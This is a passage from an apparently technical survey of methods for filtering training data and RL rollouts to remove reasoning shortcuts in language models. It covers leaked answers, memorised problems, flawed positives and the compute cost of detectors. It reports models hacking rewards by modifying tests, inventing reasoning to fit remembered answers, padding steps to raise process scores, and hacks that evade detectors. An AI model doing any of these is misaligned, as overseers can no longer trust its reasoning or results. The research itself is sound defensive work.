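The cause is the first token of each step, which is hard to predict because it often determines where the reasoning goes next. The tokens after it are easier to predict. In the sentence "But again, only some cases are covered", the first token has a log probability of −6.69, and the average is −2.15 with that token and −1.51 without it.

If Z is the number of steps divided by the number of tokens, the score is exactly

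average = Z × average of first tokens + (1 − Z) × average of other tokens

Suppose the first token of each step averages −6 and all other tokens average −0.4. A solution with 10 tokens per step has Z = 0.1 and scores −0.96, while one with 60 tokens per step has Z = 0.017 and scores −0.49. The second solution ranks higher because its steps are longer, even though its tokens are no easier to predict at the same point in a step.

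Wang, Miao and colleagues propose two corrections. The simpler one leaves out all first tokens, which gives both solutions in the example a score of −0.4. The other uses linear regression to estimate how much the score changes with Z when the two averages stay the same, and subtracts that effect:

corrected score = average log probability − γZ

They estimated γ at −0.68 for the data from all four teachers.

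The table shows the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base after SFT on 4,000 of the 16,000 solutions. AIME25 has 30 competition problems, and MATH500 has 500 problems.

| How the solutions were chosen | AIME25 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average log probability | 15.8% | 59.4% |
| Highest local score (average of step averages, with limited context) | 20.8% | 71.6% |
| At random | 24.2% | 73.2% |
| Longest solutions | 26.7% | 77.8% |
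| Highest average without first tokens | 28.3% | 77.8% |
| Highest score after regression | 30.8% | 80.0% |
| Lowest score after regression | 28.3% | 77.4% |

Ranking by average log probability was much worse than choosing at random. Correcting the score with the regression raised the MATH500 result by 20.6 points, but about two thirds of that gain only brought it back to the level of random selection. The corrected score beat random selection by 6.8 points, more than sampling error alone would readily explain. It also beat the original ranking with the three other models tested, and on a second dataset.

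It is less clear that the corrected score identifies better solutions. Solutions with the *lowest* corrected scores also gave better results than random ones, and trailed those with the highest scores by only 2.6 points on MATH500. For the other three models, the gap was 2.0 to 6.4 points. Choosing the longest solutions, which requires no model, worked as well on MATH500 as leaving out the first tokens.

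It is also unclear why the regression correction gave better results than leaving out the first tokens. In the example above, a γ of −0.68 narrows the gap between the two solutions only from 0.47 to 0.41, whereas leaving out the first tokens closes it. Part of the improvement may come from the mix of teachers. One teacher, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, wrote longer steps and received consistently higher log probabilities, and Wang, Miao and colleagues note that the uncorrected rankings drew too heavily on a single teacher. Ranking each teacher's solutions separately would help to show how much the mix matters, but they did not report such a test.

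The same bias could affect a shortcut indicator based on a solution's average loss, since the loss is the negative log probability. A filter that drops solutions with unusually low loss, on the theory that they are easy to copy, would tend to drop those with long steps. Scores that subtract one loss from another for the same text, like the image test of Dong and colleagues, should be less affected, because both losses include the same first tokens. Before training, developers can compare the step lengths, total lengths and teachers of the solutions they keep with those of the solutions they drop. A large difference doesn't prove that the filter is wrong, but it gives them something specific to test against a random selection of the same size.

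## Screening prompts and rollouts in reinforcement learning

Developers can screen the prompts for reinforcement learning once, before training, much as they screen solutions for SFT. Rollouts are harder to screen because each update changes how the model writes them, and the screen influences those updates.

### Turning multiple choice into open answers

Guessing is one of the easier shortcuts to deal with before training. Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, give a simple formula for the reward that luck adds. If the model reasons validly with probability α, and invalid reasoning still reaches the right answer with probability ε, then

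expected reward ≈ α + ε(1 − α)

Suppose a model can properly solve a problem in 10% of its attempts. With an open-ended answer, ε is usually close to 0, so nearly every correct rollout comes from properly solving the problem. With four options and random guessing, ε is 0.25, so the model is right 32.5% of the time and 69% of its correct rollouts are lucky guesses. Even with ten options, 47% of its correct rollouts are lucky guesses.

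Many developers therefore remove the options, as ByteDance did for its image problems. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) deleted the wrong options from 638,000 college-level exam questions and kept the right one as the reference answer. *FEVO* (2025), a project on financial reasoning, used the options of one question to write several open-ended questions. It then kept only questions whose reference answer was easy to compare with a solution, which helped to reduce the set to 32,000.

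That last step is necessary because some questions, such as "Which of the following is true?", have no single answer without the options. Open answers are also harder to grade, since the same answer can take many forms. ByteDance prefers fixed rules to a judge model wherever possible, because a model in training can learn to exploit the judge. Converting a question with a numerical answer removes most guessing with little downside. If the answer is a sentence, the model may just exploit the judge instead of guessing.

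Keeping the options in multiple-choice questions can also work. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) reports that even two-option questions can be effective for training if the wrong option is good enough. One plausible reason is that when the wrong option is based on a common mistake, rollouts that make the mistake will choose it and be marked wrong. If the wrong option were careless, those rollouts would match neither option and end in a guess. *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (2025) converted open-ended tasks into a choice between a better and a worse response, so that a simple rule could check the result. It shuffled the two responses to prevent the model from learning to favor one position, but a model that guesses is still right half the time.

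### Removing leaked answers

A developer can search each prompt for its own reference answer. This would find the 0 in front of the horse problem, but it would miss a leak written as 3×3+3. It would also flag many prompts that leak nothing, since a problem whose answer is 2 often contains a 2. The search is therefore better for drawing up a shortlist, which the developer can check with the counterfactual test. For programming agents, she also has to search the files the agent can open, because the leak may be there instead of in the prompt.

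Once she has confirmed a leak, deleting it is better than dropping the prompt, because the problem stays available for training.

### Problems the model has already seen

A model may also remember an answer from earlier training, in which case the prompt contains nothing to delete. *To Reason or to Fabricate* (Lin, Zhang and Feng, 2026) traces several popular reinforcement learning datasets to sources that models have often seen before. SimpleRL-Zoo, for example, consists of training problems from GSM8K and MATH. Wu and colleagues (2025) reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce up to 54.6% of MATH prompts exactly.

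A model that has memorized an answer can make up the reasoning afterwards. In one of Lin and colleagues' examples, a medical exam question describes an infection with the bacterium that causes whooping cough. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the model chose the right option and would have received full reward, but its explanation named a different bacterium. The explanation attributed the whooping cough toxin's effects to that bacterium and stated that laboratories isolate it using the culture medium for whooping cough.

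The obvious remedy is to drop problems that appeared earlier. Developers can search their own SFT data for matches. They often can't search the pretraining data, but they can give the model the first part of a problem and check whether it completes the text. Lin and colleagues argue against strict removal, because good problems are scarce and a model also needs them in the earlier stages. Their method, HIPPO, keeps the problems and changes the reward:

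1. The model attempts each problem as usual.
2. The same model also writes eight responses to a version of the prompt that contains the correct answer.
3. A small judge model compares each correct rollout with these hinted responses. It sees each pair in both orders, which cancels any preference for the first or second position.
4. If the rollout wins more than half of the comparisons, it earns a bonus of 0.25 on top of 1 for the correct answer and 1 for the right format.

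The hinted responses contain reasoning written to fit a known answer. A rollout that only justifies a remembered answer should closely resemble them and so rarely win.

To test this, the researchers created the overlap themselves. They took about 5,000 mathematics problems and 5,000 medical questions that the original model solved at most half the time. They fine-tuned the model on the final answers, with written reasoning for only 20% of the data, and then ran reinforcement learning on the same problems.

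| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Average after mathematics training | Average after medical training |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 50.8% | 47.4% |
| SFT, then ordinary reinforcement learning | 54.0% | 53.0% |
| SFT, then HIPPO | 55.5% | 55.4% |

HIPPO led by only 1.0 and 0.5 points on the benchmarks that supplied the training problems. Its lead was larger on some others, including 3.4 points on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. However, more than half of its medical lead came from one group of genetics questions, where accuracy rose from 25.0% to 32.8%.

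Lin and colleagues also compared how predictable the model's correct responses were to the model itself when the reasoning came before the answer and when it came after. On the repeated problems, putting the reasoning first had an advantage of 6.08 after SFT, which fell to 0.93 after ordinary reinforcement learning. On MATH-500, the advantage fell less, from 6.92 to 4.28. This suggests that the reasoning became less necessary for reaching the answer on problems from earlier training. The comparison isn't clean, though, because the researchers treat MATH-500 as unseen but list MATH among the sources that models have already encountered.

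The experiment supports HIPPO as a way to train on repeated problems, but it doesn't show that removing them would be worse, because no model was trained on a set without them. Fine-tuning on bare answers is also a much stronger form of exposure than having a problem appear somewhere in the pretraining data.

### Difficulty filters serve another purpose

Reinforcement learning pipelines use other filters that can look like protection against shortcuts. ByteDance discarded image problems that strong models failed in all 16 attempts, and during training it removed problems that the model solved more than 90% of the time. Another common technique, dynamic sampling, saves compute by leaving out groups whose rollouts all earned the same reward.

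These filters measure only how often the model earns the reward. Suppose the model can't solve a four-option question and guesses at random. A group of eight rollouts then has a 90% chance of containing both right and wrong answers, so the question usually passes as suitably difficult. If the same question were asked without the options, all eight answers would be wrong, and dynamic sampling would exclude it.

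A prompt that leaks its answer also passes dynamic sampling as long as the model copies the answer in only some rollouts. Once every rollout copies it, dynamic sampling drops the group, but by then the model has learned the shortcut.

### What to do with a flagged rollout

Prompt screening can't catch every shortcut, so some developers also check the rollouts. Suppose four of the eight rollouts in a GRPO group reach the right answer, two of them by a shortcut, and a detector flags exactly those two. The table shows the resulting advantages if a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0.

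| Treatment of the two shortcuts | Genuine solutions | Shortcuts | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| Drop them and recompute the advantages | +1.41 | – | −0.71 |
| Score them zero | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |

If the developer does nothing, the model learns to use the shortcut as much as to solve the problem. Dropping the two shortcut rollouts reinforces the genuine solutions without directly training the model for or against the shortcut. Scoring them zero reinforces the genuine solutions further and makes the shortcut less likely. But because the shortcut rollouts then get the same score as wrong answers, the model may also unlearn the correct steps they contain.

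A false alarm does more harm when flagged rollouts score zero than when they are dropped. If the detector flags a genuine solution, dropping it loses one good example, while scoring it zero pushes the model away from sound reasoning.

The choice also matters when all eight rollouts reach the right answer but two of them use a shortcut. Dropping those two leaves six equal rewards and no training signal. Scoring them zero gives the genuine solutions an advantage of +0.58 and the shortcuts −1.73, so the model can still learn to prefer genuine solutions. If every correct rollout in a group uses a shortcut, both methods leave only equal rewards, so the group provides no training signal.

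Developers can also screen individual steps within a rollout. When training agents that use tools, ByteDance uses fixed rules to identify useless steps, such as malformed or repeated tool calls. These steps get an advantage of zero instead of a positive one if the rollout succeeds, and keep their negative advantage if it fails. This suits cases where the bad step is easy to locate, but it wouldn't help with a remembered answer that affects the whole solution.

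### Penalising flawed positives

Researchers have mostly tested rollout screening on flawed positives, which have a correct final answer but faulty reasoning. One example from Ye, Yu and colleagues asks for the smallest number of weighings needed to identify a counterfeit among four coins that should weigh 1, 2, 3 and 5 grams. The counterfeit's weight differs from what it should be. The model first weighs the 1 and 2 gram coins against the 3 and 5 gram coins and treats a difference as evidence of the counterfeit, but the two sides should differ even if all the coins are genuine. The rest of the argument has no basis, yet the final answer, 2, is correct.

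In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had Qwen3-32B judge solutions with correct final answers from three language models. It found faulty reasoning in 20% to 40% of these solutions, which are called flawed positives. To estimate how this share changes during training, they sorted problems by how often a model solved them. Flawed positives were most common on problems the model rarely solved, which suggests that they should become rarer as a model improves.

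In an actual training run with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, however, the share stayed near 30% while accuracy rose. Ding and colleagues attribute this to the reward, which is the same for flawed and sound solutions. Another possible reason is that the model began to solve harder problems as it improved, and flawed positives are more common on those problems.

Qwen3-32B is too slow to check every rollout in training, so they trained a smaller detector based on Qwen3-4B-Instruct. They collected correct answers from several models and had Qwen3-32B mark the first faulty step in each, three times. They kept a solution only if all three verdicts agreed. The detector then learned through reinforcement learning, with the reward

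reward = 1 − |predicted step − marked step| / number of steps

for recognising a flawed solution. If a solution has ten steps and the detector names step 7 instead of step 4, it earns 0.7. It earns 1 for recognising a sound solution and −1 for a wrong verdict. The distance term makes a lucky "flawed" verdict less valuable. On a benchmark of correct answers, 87.5% of the solutions the detector flagged were really flawed, and it found 91.4% of all flawed ones. The untrained model found 97.9%, but only 69.4% of its flags were right, often because it objected to trivial matters such as an unsimplified fraction.

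In the main training run, a genuine solution gets a reward of 1, a flawed positive 0 and a wrong answer −1. In the group of eight above, this gives the two genuine solutions an advantage of +1.51, the two flawed positives +0.30 and the four wrong answers −0.90. Training still reinforces the flawed positives, but much less than the genuine solutions. If the model later produces four genuine solutions, two flawed positives and two wrong answers, the advantages become +0.90, −0.30 and −1.51. Flawed positives have a negative advantage whenever genuine solutions outnumber wrong answers in the group.

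The table compares Qwen2.5-32B after ordinary training and after training with FAPO. The last two columns give the share of correct answers that Qwen3-32B judged flawed.

| Benchmark | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, FAPO | Flawed, ordinary | Flawed, FAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | 38.9% | 42.4% | 15.5% | 7.1% |
| AIME25 | 29.5% | 33.5% | 10.9% | 1.7% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 51.0% | 53.1% | 45.7% | 42.0% |

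Average accuracy over six benchmarks rose from 51.0% to 54.8%. The share of flawed answers fell sharply on the two mathematics competitions but hardly at all on GPQA-Diamond, which is multiple choice. The training problems were all mathematical.

Qwen3-32B also labelled the detector's training data, so it isn't an independent judge of the outcome. Ding and colleagues checked 20 correct answers per model and benchmark by hand and found that the number of flawed ones fell from 4 to 2 on AIME24, from 1 to 0 on AIME25 and from 10 to 7 on GPQA-Diamond. These counts are consistent in direction but too small to be conclusive.

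Flawed positives also don't correspond exactly to shortcuts. The definition requires only one invalid step, so it covers a response with an accidental error that doesn't affect the answer. A response that copied the answer and then gave flawless reasoning would not count as flawed, even though copying is a shortcut.

### Should training tolerate flawed positives at first?

Ding and colleagues let the model learn from flawed positives early on. A model that rarely solves a problem properly has few good rollouts to learn from, and a solution with one bad step may still contain several useful steps. When they scored flawed positives the same as wrong answers in a preliminary experiment, the model ended up better than with ordinary training but improved more slowly at first.

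Their own comparison of penalties gives less support for being lenient. They trained the 7-billion-parameter model with four different rewards for a flawed positive:

| Reward for a flawed positive | Score of the trained model |
|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary training) | 32.1 |
| 1/3 | 34.6 |
| 0 (standard FAPO) | 36.8 |
| −1/3 | 39.6 |

(Ding and colleagues label 1/3 and −1/3 as the size of the penalty, but by their own formula these are the rewards that remain after it.)

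The harshest penalty in the table gave the best result. It still tolerates flawed positives until there are half as many genuine solutions as wrong answers. The table doesn't include a reward of −1, which would treat flawed positives as wrong from the start, so it can't show whether tolerating them early on is better.

Tolerating flawed positives can also reinforce shortcuts on hard problems. If a group contains four flawed positives, four wrong answers and no genuine solution, FAPO gives the flawed positives an advantage of +1, as ordinary GRPO does, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels FAPO's reduction in their reward. This may be useful if the flawed solutions are nearly right, but if they are copied answers or exploit the grader, the model learns the shortcut at full strength on problems it can't solve. The argument for tolerance therefore applies to incomplete or slightly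 faulty reasoning, and developers have little reason to tolerate solutions that rely on known leaks or grader errors.

### Keeping rollouts where process and outcome agree

Ye, Yu and colleagues rank rollouts instead of penalising them. Their method, PROF, uses a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution:

1. Generate more rollouts than the update needs, and grade the final answers.
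2. Average the step scores of each rollout. Lower the average if the rollout has only one step or too many.
3. Divide the rollouts into correct and wrong ones, and keep numbers from each group that are as equal as possible.
4. Keep the correct rollouts with the highest averages. Choose the wrong ones at random (PROF-POS), or keep those with the lowest averages (PROF-BOTH).

Suppose a group has four correct and four wrong rollouts, two of the correct ones use shortcuts, and the update needs four rollouts in total. PROF keeps two correct and two wrong rollouts. If the process reward model ranks the two shortcuts below the two genuine solutions, PROF drops both shortcuts. But if only two of the eight rollouts are correct, PROF keeps both, however poor their reasoning. The filter is therefore least able to remove flawed positives on problems that the model rarely solves, where Ding and colleagues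 found them to be most common.

Wrong solutions often contain several correct steps, so ranking the two groups together can distort the balance between right and wrong answers. Ranking them separately also prevents this problem. In the researchers' tests, joint ranking did worst of all the variants.

To test the filter, they sampled 2,000 responses from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Claude, Anthropic's language model, judged 26.3% of those with correct answers to have flawed solutions. Dropping the half with the lower process scores removed 65.9% of the flawed solutions, compared with about 50% expected from dropping a random half. By Claude's judgments, about 18% of the remaining solutions were still flawed.

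The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks. "Blended reward" means adding the process score directly to the outcome reward.

| Model | GRPO | Blended reward | PROF-POS | PROF-BOTH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.2% | 35.3% | 40.2% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.9% | 47.3% | 50.6% | 51.7% |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct | 23.6% | 15.7% | 25.4% | 22.7% |

PROF-POS beat ordinary GRPO with all three models, though by only 0.7 points with the 7-billion-parameter model. PROF-BOTH did worse than GRPO with LLaMA. The process reward model was trained on output from Qwen models and may judge LLaMA's steps less reliably. PROF-POS depends less on those judgements because it chooses incorrect rollouts at random.

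The evidence for better reasoning is weaker. Claude found flaws in 8% of the correct answers from the trained GRPO model and 6% of those from the trained PROF model. Ye, Yu and colleagues acknowledge that such an audit can't replace careful human judgement. Ordinary GRPO had apparently removed most of the flaws without a filter, whereas Ding and colleagues measured a rate that stayed at 30%. The two teams used different judges and problems, so neither the 8% nor the 30% is a general rate.

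The researchers also restarted solutions from each step and measured how often the model then reached the right answer. PROF's steps scored higher on all five benchmarks, by 9.2% to 37.4%. This test is poor evidence against shortcuts, because a solution that states a remembered answer in its first line would also score well at every later step. TRACE treats such early success as a warning sign.

### Selecting for what the detector misses

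The main objection to screening rollouts is that it can strengthen the shortcuts it misses. Suppose the four correct rollouts in the group of eight are one genuine solution, two shortcuts that the detector flags and one shortcut that it misses. Without a filter, the missed shortcut has an advantage of +1. If the developer scores the flagged rollouts zero, the missed shortcut's advantage rises to +1.73, the same as that of the genuine solution. Dropping the flagged rollouts raises the advantage to +1.41.

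The filter thus removes the detected shortcuts that would compete with any it misses. If a missed shortcut is easier than solving the problem, it can spread while the number of flags falls. A developer who watches only the flags would conclude that the filter had worked. Ward and colleagues found in their reinforcement learning experiments that hacking persisted in forms their detector missed.

Fine-grained scores are even easier to exploit. With the blended reward in the table above, the model learned to raise its average step score by writing longer, more repetitive solutions, and its accuracy fell below that of ordinary GRPO. When Ding and colleagues rewarded the share of steps before the first error, their model wrote only the steps it was confident about.

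PROF reduces this pressure because a higher process score can help a rollout stay in the training set but doesn't increase its reward. Unlike the blended method's solutions, PROF's did not grow uncontrollably long during training. Some pressure remains, however, because a correct rollout with empty but well-scored steps can still displace a brief, sound one.

A better detector leaves fewer shortcuts for training to reinforce. *ContextRL* (Lu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives the judge a full reference solution instead of just the final answer, so that it can reject rollouts that reach the correct answer through faulty reasoning. It reports that Qwen3-VL-8B, an image and text model, performed comparably to the 32-billion-parameter version. The method also gives the model a second attempt at problems it failed, with a report on its mistakes, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the judge.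 The judge model wrote the reference solutions itself, and it may reject valid solutions that use a different approach.

Even with a good detector, developers need an independent check that isn't used in the reward or the filter. Ward and colleagues, for example, used held-out tests and a version of the task in which hacking was impossible. If flags fall from 30% to 5% of correct rollouts and the independent check shows the same decline, the filter has probably worked, but if the check shows no decline, the shortcuts have probably changed form. The check will gradually become less independent if developers repeatedly adjust training to improve its result.

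The other response is to do as much of the screening as possible before training. Removing a leak, or rewriting a multiple-choice question without its options, changes the task for good, whatever the model writes later. A fixed screen can still miss patterns that the model learns to exploit only during training, as the blind filter for video questions did, so the independent check is still needed.

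## What screening costs in data and compute

Screening samples before training usually takes less compute than screening rollouts, because the developer scores each sample only once. The requirements vary a lot between indicators: some need one or two passes over the text, while others need dozens of sampled answers or a set of examples known to be clean. Nearly every filter also removes good samples along with those that contain shortcuts, which leaves less data for training.

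### The work per sample

A forward pass runs a text through the model and gives the probability of each token. A backward pass then computes the gradient and takes about twice as much arithmetic, so training on a sample once takes about as much arithmetic as three forward passes. Sampling an answer takes about as much arithmetic per token as a forward pass, but it is slower because the model generates tokens one at a time.

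The table shows the work that screening adds to ordinary training for each sample. The last column leaves out the answer key and the grader, which the developer already has.

| Indicator | Forward passes | Backward passes | Sampled answers | Judge calls | Labelled examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind filter for video questions | – | – | 3 short ones | – | – |
| Loss with and without the image | 2 | – | – | – | – |
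| Edited answers (DynaCF) | Up to 4, or 6 for code | – | – | – | – |
| Truncated traces (TRACE) | 1 | – | 5 per cut in mathematics | – | – |
| Language-model judge | – | – | – | 1 | – |
| Process reward model | 1, by the reward model | – | – | – | – |
| Gradient fingerprints | 2 | 1 | – | – | 32 per checkpoint |
| ShortcutScore | 1.6 per epoch | 1.6 per epoch | – | – | 500 in total |

Truncated traces can be processed in a single forward pass only if the software stores the intermediate results and continues from them at each cut. With nine cuts, the model then samples 45 answers per trace. The confidence measure of Zhang and colleagues requires no sampled answers, which helps explain why it was about eleven times faster in mathematics.

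For fingerprints, one of the two forward passes is used to choose the layers, which saves more time than it takes. Wang, Pham and colleagues report 2.82 minutes with adapters on the selected layers, 10.20 minutes with adapters on all layers and 120 minutes with the full model. The first option is therefore 3.6 times faster than the second and 43 times faster than the third. (Their main text gives 3.6 for the comparison with the full model, which doesn't match these times.) They label the times as minutes per sample, but a forward and backward pass through a model with 4 billion parameters should take seconds at most, so the ratios are more trustworthy than the units. The fastest option was also more accurate than adapters on all layers, with an F1 of 0.83 compared with 0.73 on the AR-LSAT logic questions after 5 training steps.

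### Why the ShortcutScore figure may not carry over

Cao and colleagues report that training with ShortcutScore and gradient surgery takes about 2.5 times as long as ordinary SFT. They measured this on their 3.2-million-parameter model, where a run on 2,000 samples took about a minute on an Apple computer. Nobody has shown how much the method slows training on a model a thousand times larger.

The batch size may explain most of why training takes 2.5 times as long. The method recomputes the validation gradient every five steps, or 320 training samples. If it uses all 500 validation samples each time, it processes about 1.6 validation samples per training sample, which would make training 2.6 times as long. With batches of 512 instead of 64, recomputing the gradient every five steps would add only 20% to ordinary training time. Cao and colleagues instead attribute the overhead to computing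 a separate gradient for each sample and to the surgery.

Calculating the concentration R could also take much more compute, because it requires the gradient norm of each token separately, and an ordinary backward pass gives only the gradient summed over all tokens. The direct method runs one backward pass per token. That is practical for the short outputs of a synthetic task, but a trace of 1,000 tokens would need 1,000 passes. On a large model, a developer would have to approximate R.

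### Rescoring during training

The figures for DynaCF, which edits the chosen answer in a preference pair, are more realistic. Liu and colleagues report a relative cost of 1.12 for a reward model with 4 billion parameters and 1.13 for one with 8 billion. DynaCF generates the edits before training using fixed rules, so the main extra work is scoring them.

The 12% overhead is lower than expected from the table. Training on a pair takes the compute of about six forward passes, three for each answer, so four edits would raise the total to about 1.67 times that of training without edits. An overhead of 12% corresponds to less than one edit per pair. Many pairs may have had few valid edits. Liu and colleagues also calculate their figures from operations per hour, which may not capture all the extra work.

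Scoring every pair once before training would save little compute. DynaCF scores each pair when it comes up in training, which happens about once because the reward models trained for a single epoch. Scoring the pairs in advance also gave worse results than not reweighting them.

### Checking once or on every rollout

In *Countdown-Code*, checking every reinforcement learning rollout would take about ten times as many checks as screening the SFT data. Khalifa and colleagues had about 16,000 written solutions to check before SFT. In reinforcement learning, they trained on 4,000 puzzles for five epochs with eight rollouts per puzzle, which makes 160,000 rollouts. A second training run would need another 160,000 checks, whereas the filtered solutions can be reused in any number of runs. This advantage is smaller for indicators that depend on the model, since their scores go out of date as the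 model changes.

Checking every rollout can still take little compute if the check needs no model, like the file comparison in *Countdown-Code*. Khalifa and colleagues tested a penalty that could be based on such a comparison, reducing the reward for a hack from 1 to between 0.25 and 0.75. Hacking fell below 20% and the true reward kept improving. Adding an instruction not to modify the tests takes even less compute, but the true reward fell to zero with the stricter of two wordings.

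A language model that judges every rollout costs much more. Ding and colleagues measured how much of the training time their detector of flawed reasoning took:

| Model in training | Tokens per rollout | Tokens per judgement | Share of time spent judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAPO-7B | 1,100 | 3,000 | 18% |
| FAPO-32B | 2,300 | 3,200 | 14% |
| Qwen3-4B | 12,000 | 3,800 | 10% |

The detector generated almost three times as much text as the 7-billion-parameter model it was checking. Its output hardly grew with longer rollouts, so its share of the time was smallest for the model with the longest rollouts. Checking therefore adds relatively less time to the training of models that reason at length.

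Ding and colleagues report a total increase in training time of less than 20%. They limited the increase partly by sending each rollout to the detector as soon as it was finished, so the detector could judge it while slower rollouts were still being generated. However, elapsed time may not reflect all the added compute, because the detector runs on its own servers.

It also leaves out the work of preparing the detector. The detector's training set contains about 85,000 solutions, and Qwen3-32B judged each one three times, which took at least 255,000 calls. Ding and colleagues then chose an early version of the detector because it wrote shorter judgements, although accuracy was still improving.

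Ye, Yu and colleagues use a process reward model in PROF that only has to read each rollout, not write a judgement of it. Generating surplus rollouts takes extra compute, but they report that PROF kept a lead of almost 2% when the methods they compared used equal compute.

### Good samples lost

The damage a filter does depends on how many of the samples it removes were good. For every 1,000 flawed solutions in Ding and colleagues' benchmark, the untrained detector catches 979 but also flags about 430 sound ones. The trained detector catches 914 and flags about 130 sound ones. Training the detector therefore saves about 300 sound solutions but lets through 65 more flawed ones.

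PROF discards more. Ye, Yu and colleagues dropped the lower-scoring half of 1,000 correct answers. Based on their percentages, this would have removed about 173 of the 263 solutions with flawed reasoning and 327 of the 737 with sound reasoning, or 44% of the sound ones. Filtering with gradient fingerprints would discard about 29% of the genuine mathematics solutions at step 10 if the two clusters were equally large and the developer discarded all of the worse one.

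These losses matter less in reinforcement learning, where the model generates new rollouts the next time the problem comes up. In a fixed SFT dataset, they are permanent unless the developer samples replacements.

Replacing rejected samples takes more attempts when the problem is hard. If a model solves a problem properly in 60% of its attempts, three attempts give a better than 90% chance of at least one genuine solution. At a success rate of 5%, the same chance takes 45 attempts, or about 80 if the filter also rejects 44% of genuine solutions. A developer who samples the same number of solutions for every problem will therefore lose mostly hard problems, and the data will look cleaner partly because the remaining problems are easier.

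Ordinary test scores may not reveal a loss of skill on harder problems. Wang, Pham and colleagues tested only on problems that a 7-billion-parameter model had solved at least once in four attempts. Filtering helped on problems of moderate difficulty, but their results would not have shown a loss on harder ones.

Rare topics are at similar risk. For example, if an indicator gives unusually high scores to geometry, a single cutoff can remove most of the geometry problems even though it removes few samples overall. Selecting within clusters of similar questions, as Dong and colleagues did with their image data, reduces this risk. A developer can at least compare the share removed from each topic and difficulty level before training.

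### Clean examples and exact checkers

Some methods need data that most developers don't have, such as the 500 clean validation samples that Cao and colleagues used. If a person needed ten minutes to check each sample for shortcuts, checking all 500 would take about 83 hours. That labor could easily cost more than the extra computation.

A much smaller set may be enough for ShortcutScore, as it was for Yang, Du and colleagues' gradient alignment, but nobody has tested this.

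An exact checker can require very few resources, as in *Countdown-Code*, or be impossible to obtain. For a program, the closest substitute is a large set of hidden tests, which someone has to write. For a mathematical argument, the final answer is easy to check but the reasoning usually isn't. In such cases, filtering offline also lets the developer use a slower, more careful check than she could run on every rollout.

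### A budget for 50,000 samples

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a 7-billion-parameter model on 50,000 written solutions for three epochs. Each prompt has 200 tokens and each solution has 1,000. Assume one GPU processes 10,000 tokens per second in a forward pass and generates 2,500 per second. One forward pass over the dataset then takes 1.7 hours, one epoch of training takes 5 hours, and the full training run takes 15 hours.

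For the fingerprint indicator, she chooses the layers on a small sample, then runs one forward and one backward pass per solution. For the truncated-trace indicator, she cuts each trace at nine points and samples five 20-token answers at each point. These are round numbers for illustration, not measurements.

| | Gradient fingerprints | Truncated traces |
|---|---|---|
| Forward passes | 1.7 hours | 1.7 hours |
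| Backward passes | 3.3 hours | – |
| Sampled answers | – | 5.0 hours |
| Total GPU time | 5.0 hours | 6.7 hours |
| Compared with training | 33% | 44% |
| Responses to inspect | 32 | None |

Truncated traces take almost 14 hours if the software reprocesses the prompt and the trace at every cut. The estimate for fingerprints is somewhat high, because small adapters reduce the compute needed for the backward pass. A judge of the same size that wrote 3,000 tokens about each solution would take about 18 hours, longer than the training itself.

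Filtering also shortens training. In this example, fingerprints cost as much as one epoch, so they pay for themselves in GPU time if

share removed × number of epochs ≥ 1

The filter would have to remove a third of the data with three training epochs, but only a fifth with the five that Wang, Pham and colleagues used.

The developer can also score a random 2,000 solutions first, which takes 12 minutes with fingerprints and 16 with truncated traces. If she then decides to screen everything, she can reuse the scores and loses almost no time. If she finds no problem, she saves the other 96% of the scoring time. If both outcomes are equally likely, she saves an expected 2.4 hours with fingerprints and 3.2 with truncated traces.

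She also has to check whether the flagged solutions use a shortcut. Labeling 200 solutions by hand at five minutes each takes 17 hours, far more than the GPU time she can expect to save. If she needs these labels anyway to choose a cutoff, scoring a subset first is worthwhile even for an indicator that takes little compute. Otherwise, it is worthwhile only when full screening takes a lot of compute, as with a large model or a judge that writes long explanations.

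A small trial can miss rare shortcuts. Suppose 1.2% of 2,000 solutions are hacks, the same rate as in *Countdown-Code*, and the detector catches 80% of hacks but also flags 10% of honest solutions. It would flag about 217 solutions, compared with 200 if there were no hacks, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Only about 19 of the 217 would be hacks, so a reviewer would have to inspect several dozen flagged solutions to be reasonably sure of seeing one. With an exact checker, testing about 250 random solutions would give a 95% chance of finding at least one hack.

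## Testing whether reasoning improved

A higher benchmark score after training on the filtered data may mean that the model reasons better, but the benchmark can contain the same shortcut as the training data. If the benchmark's questions have four options, for example, a model that has only become better at ruling out unlikely options will also score higher.

A model's score can rise while the skill it is meant to measure gets worse. Ye, Jiang and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on geometry problems with diagrams, in two separate runs of 400 steps. Accuracy on new geometry problems rose from 17.5% to 43.6% in one run and 45.3% in the other. They also showed the model pairs of plots that differed in one coordinate, and counted a pair as correct only if the model read the named point correctly in both. Accuracy on this test fell from 45.5% to 40.7% and 41.3%.

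### When the filter also shapes the test

A developer can also accidentally create an apparent gain if she uses the same test run to filter questions and to measure starting accuracy. Suppose a model gets each of 1,000 test questions right half of the time, at random. She runs it once, drops the 500 or so questions it got right, and records a starting accuracy of 0% on the rest. If she runs the model again on the remaining questions without training it, it scores about 50%.

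Collecting fresh answers from the starting model removes this false gain, but a filtered test set is still biased. The filter keeps questions that the model consistently gets wrong, so almost any change to the model is likely to raise the score. This explains part of the rise in text-only accuracy after blind filtering. It is safer to leave the test set unfiltered or to filter it with a different model.

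Judges cause a similar problem. If a judge accepts long solutions regardless of content, filtering with it teaches the model to write long solutions. Testing with the same judge then gives a higher score, even if the reasoning has not improved. Using the same check for filtering and testing does no harm when the check is exact, as in *Countdown-Code*, because it has no errors for the filter to pass on.

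### Gains from random rewards

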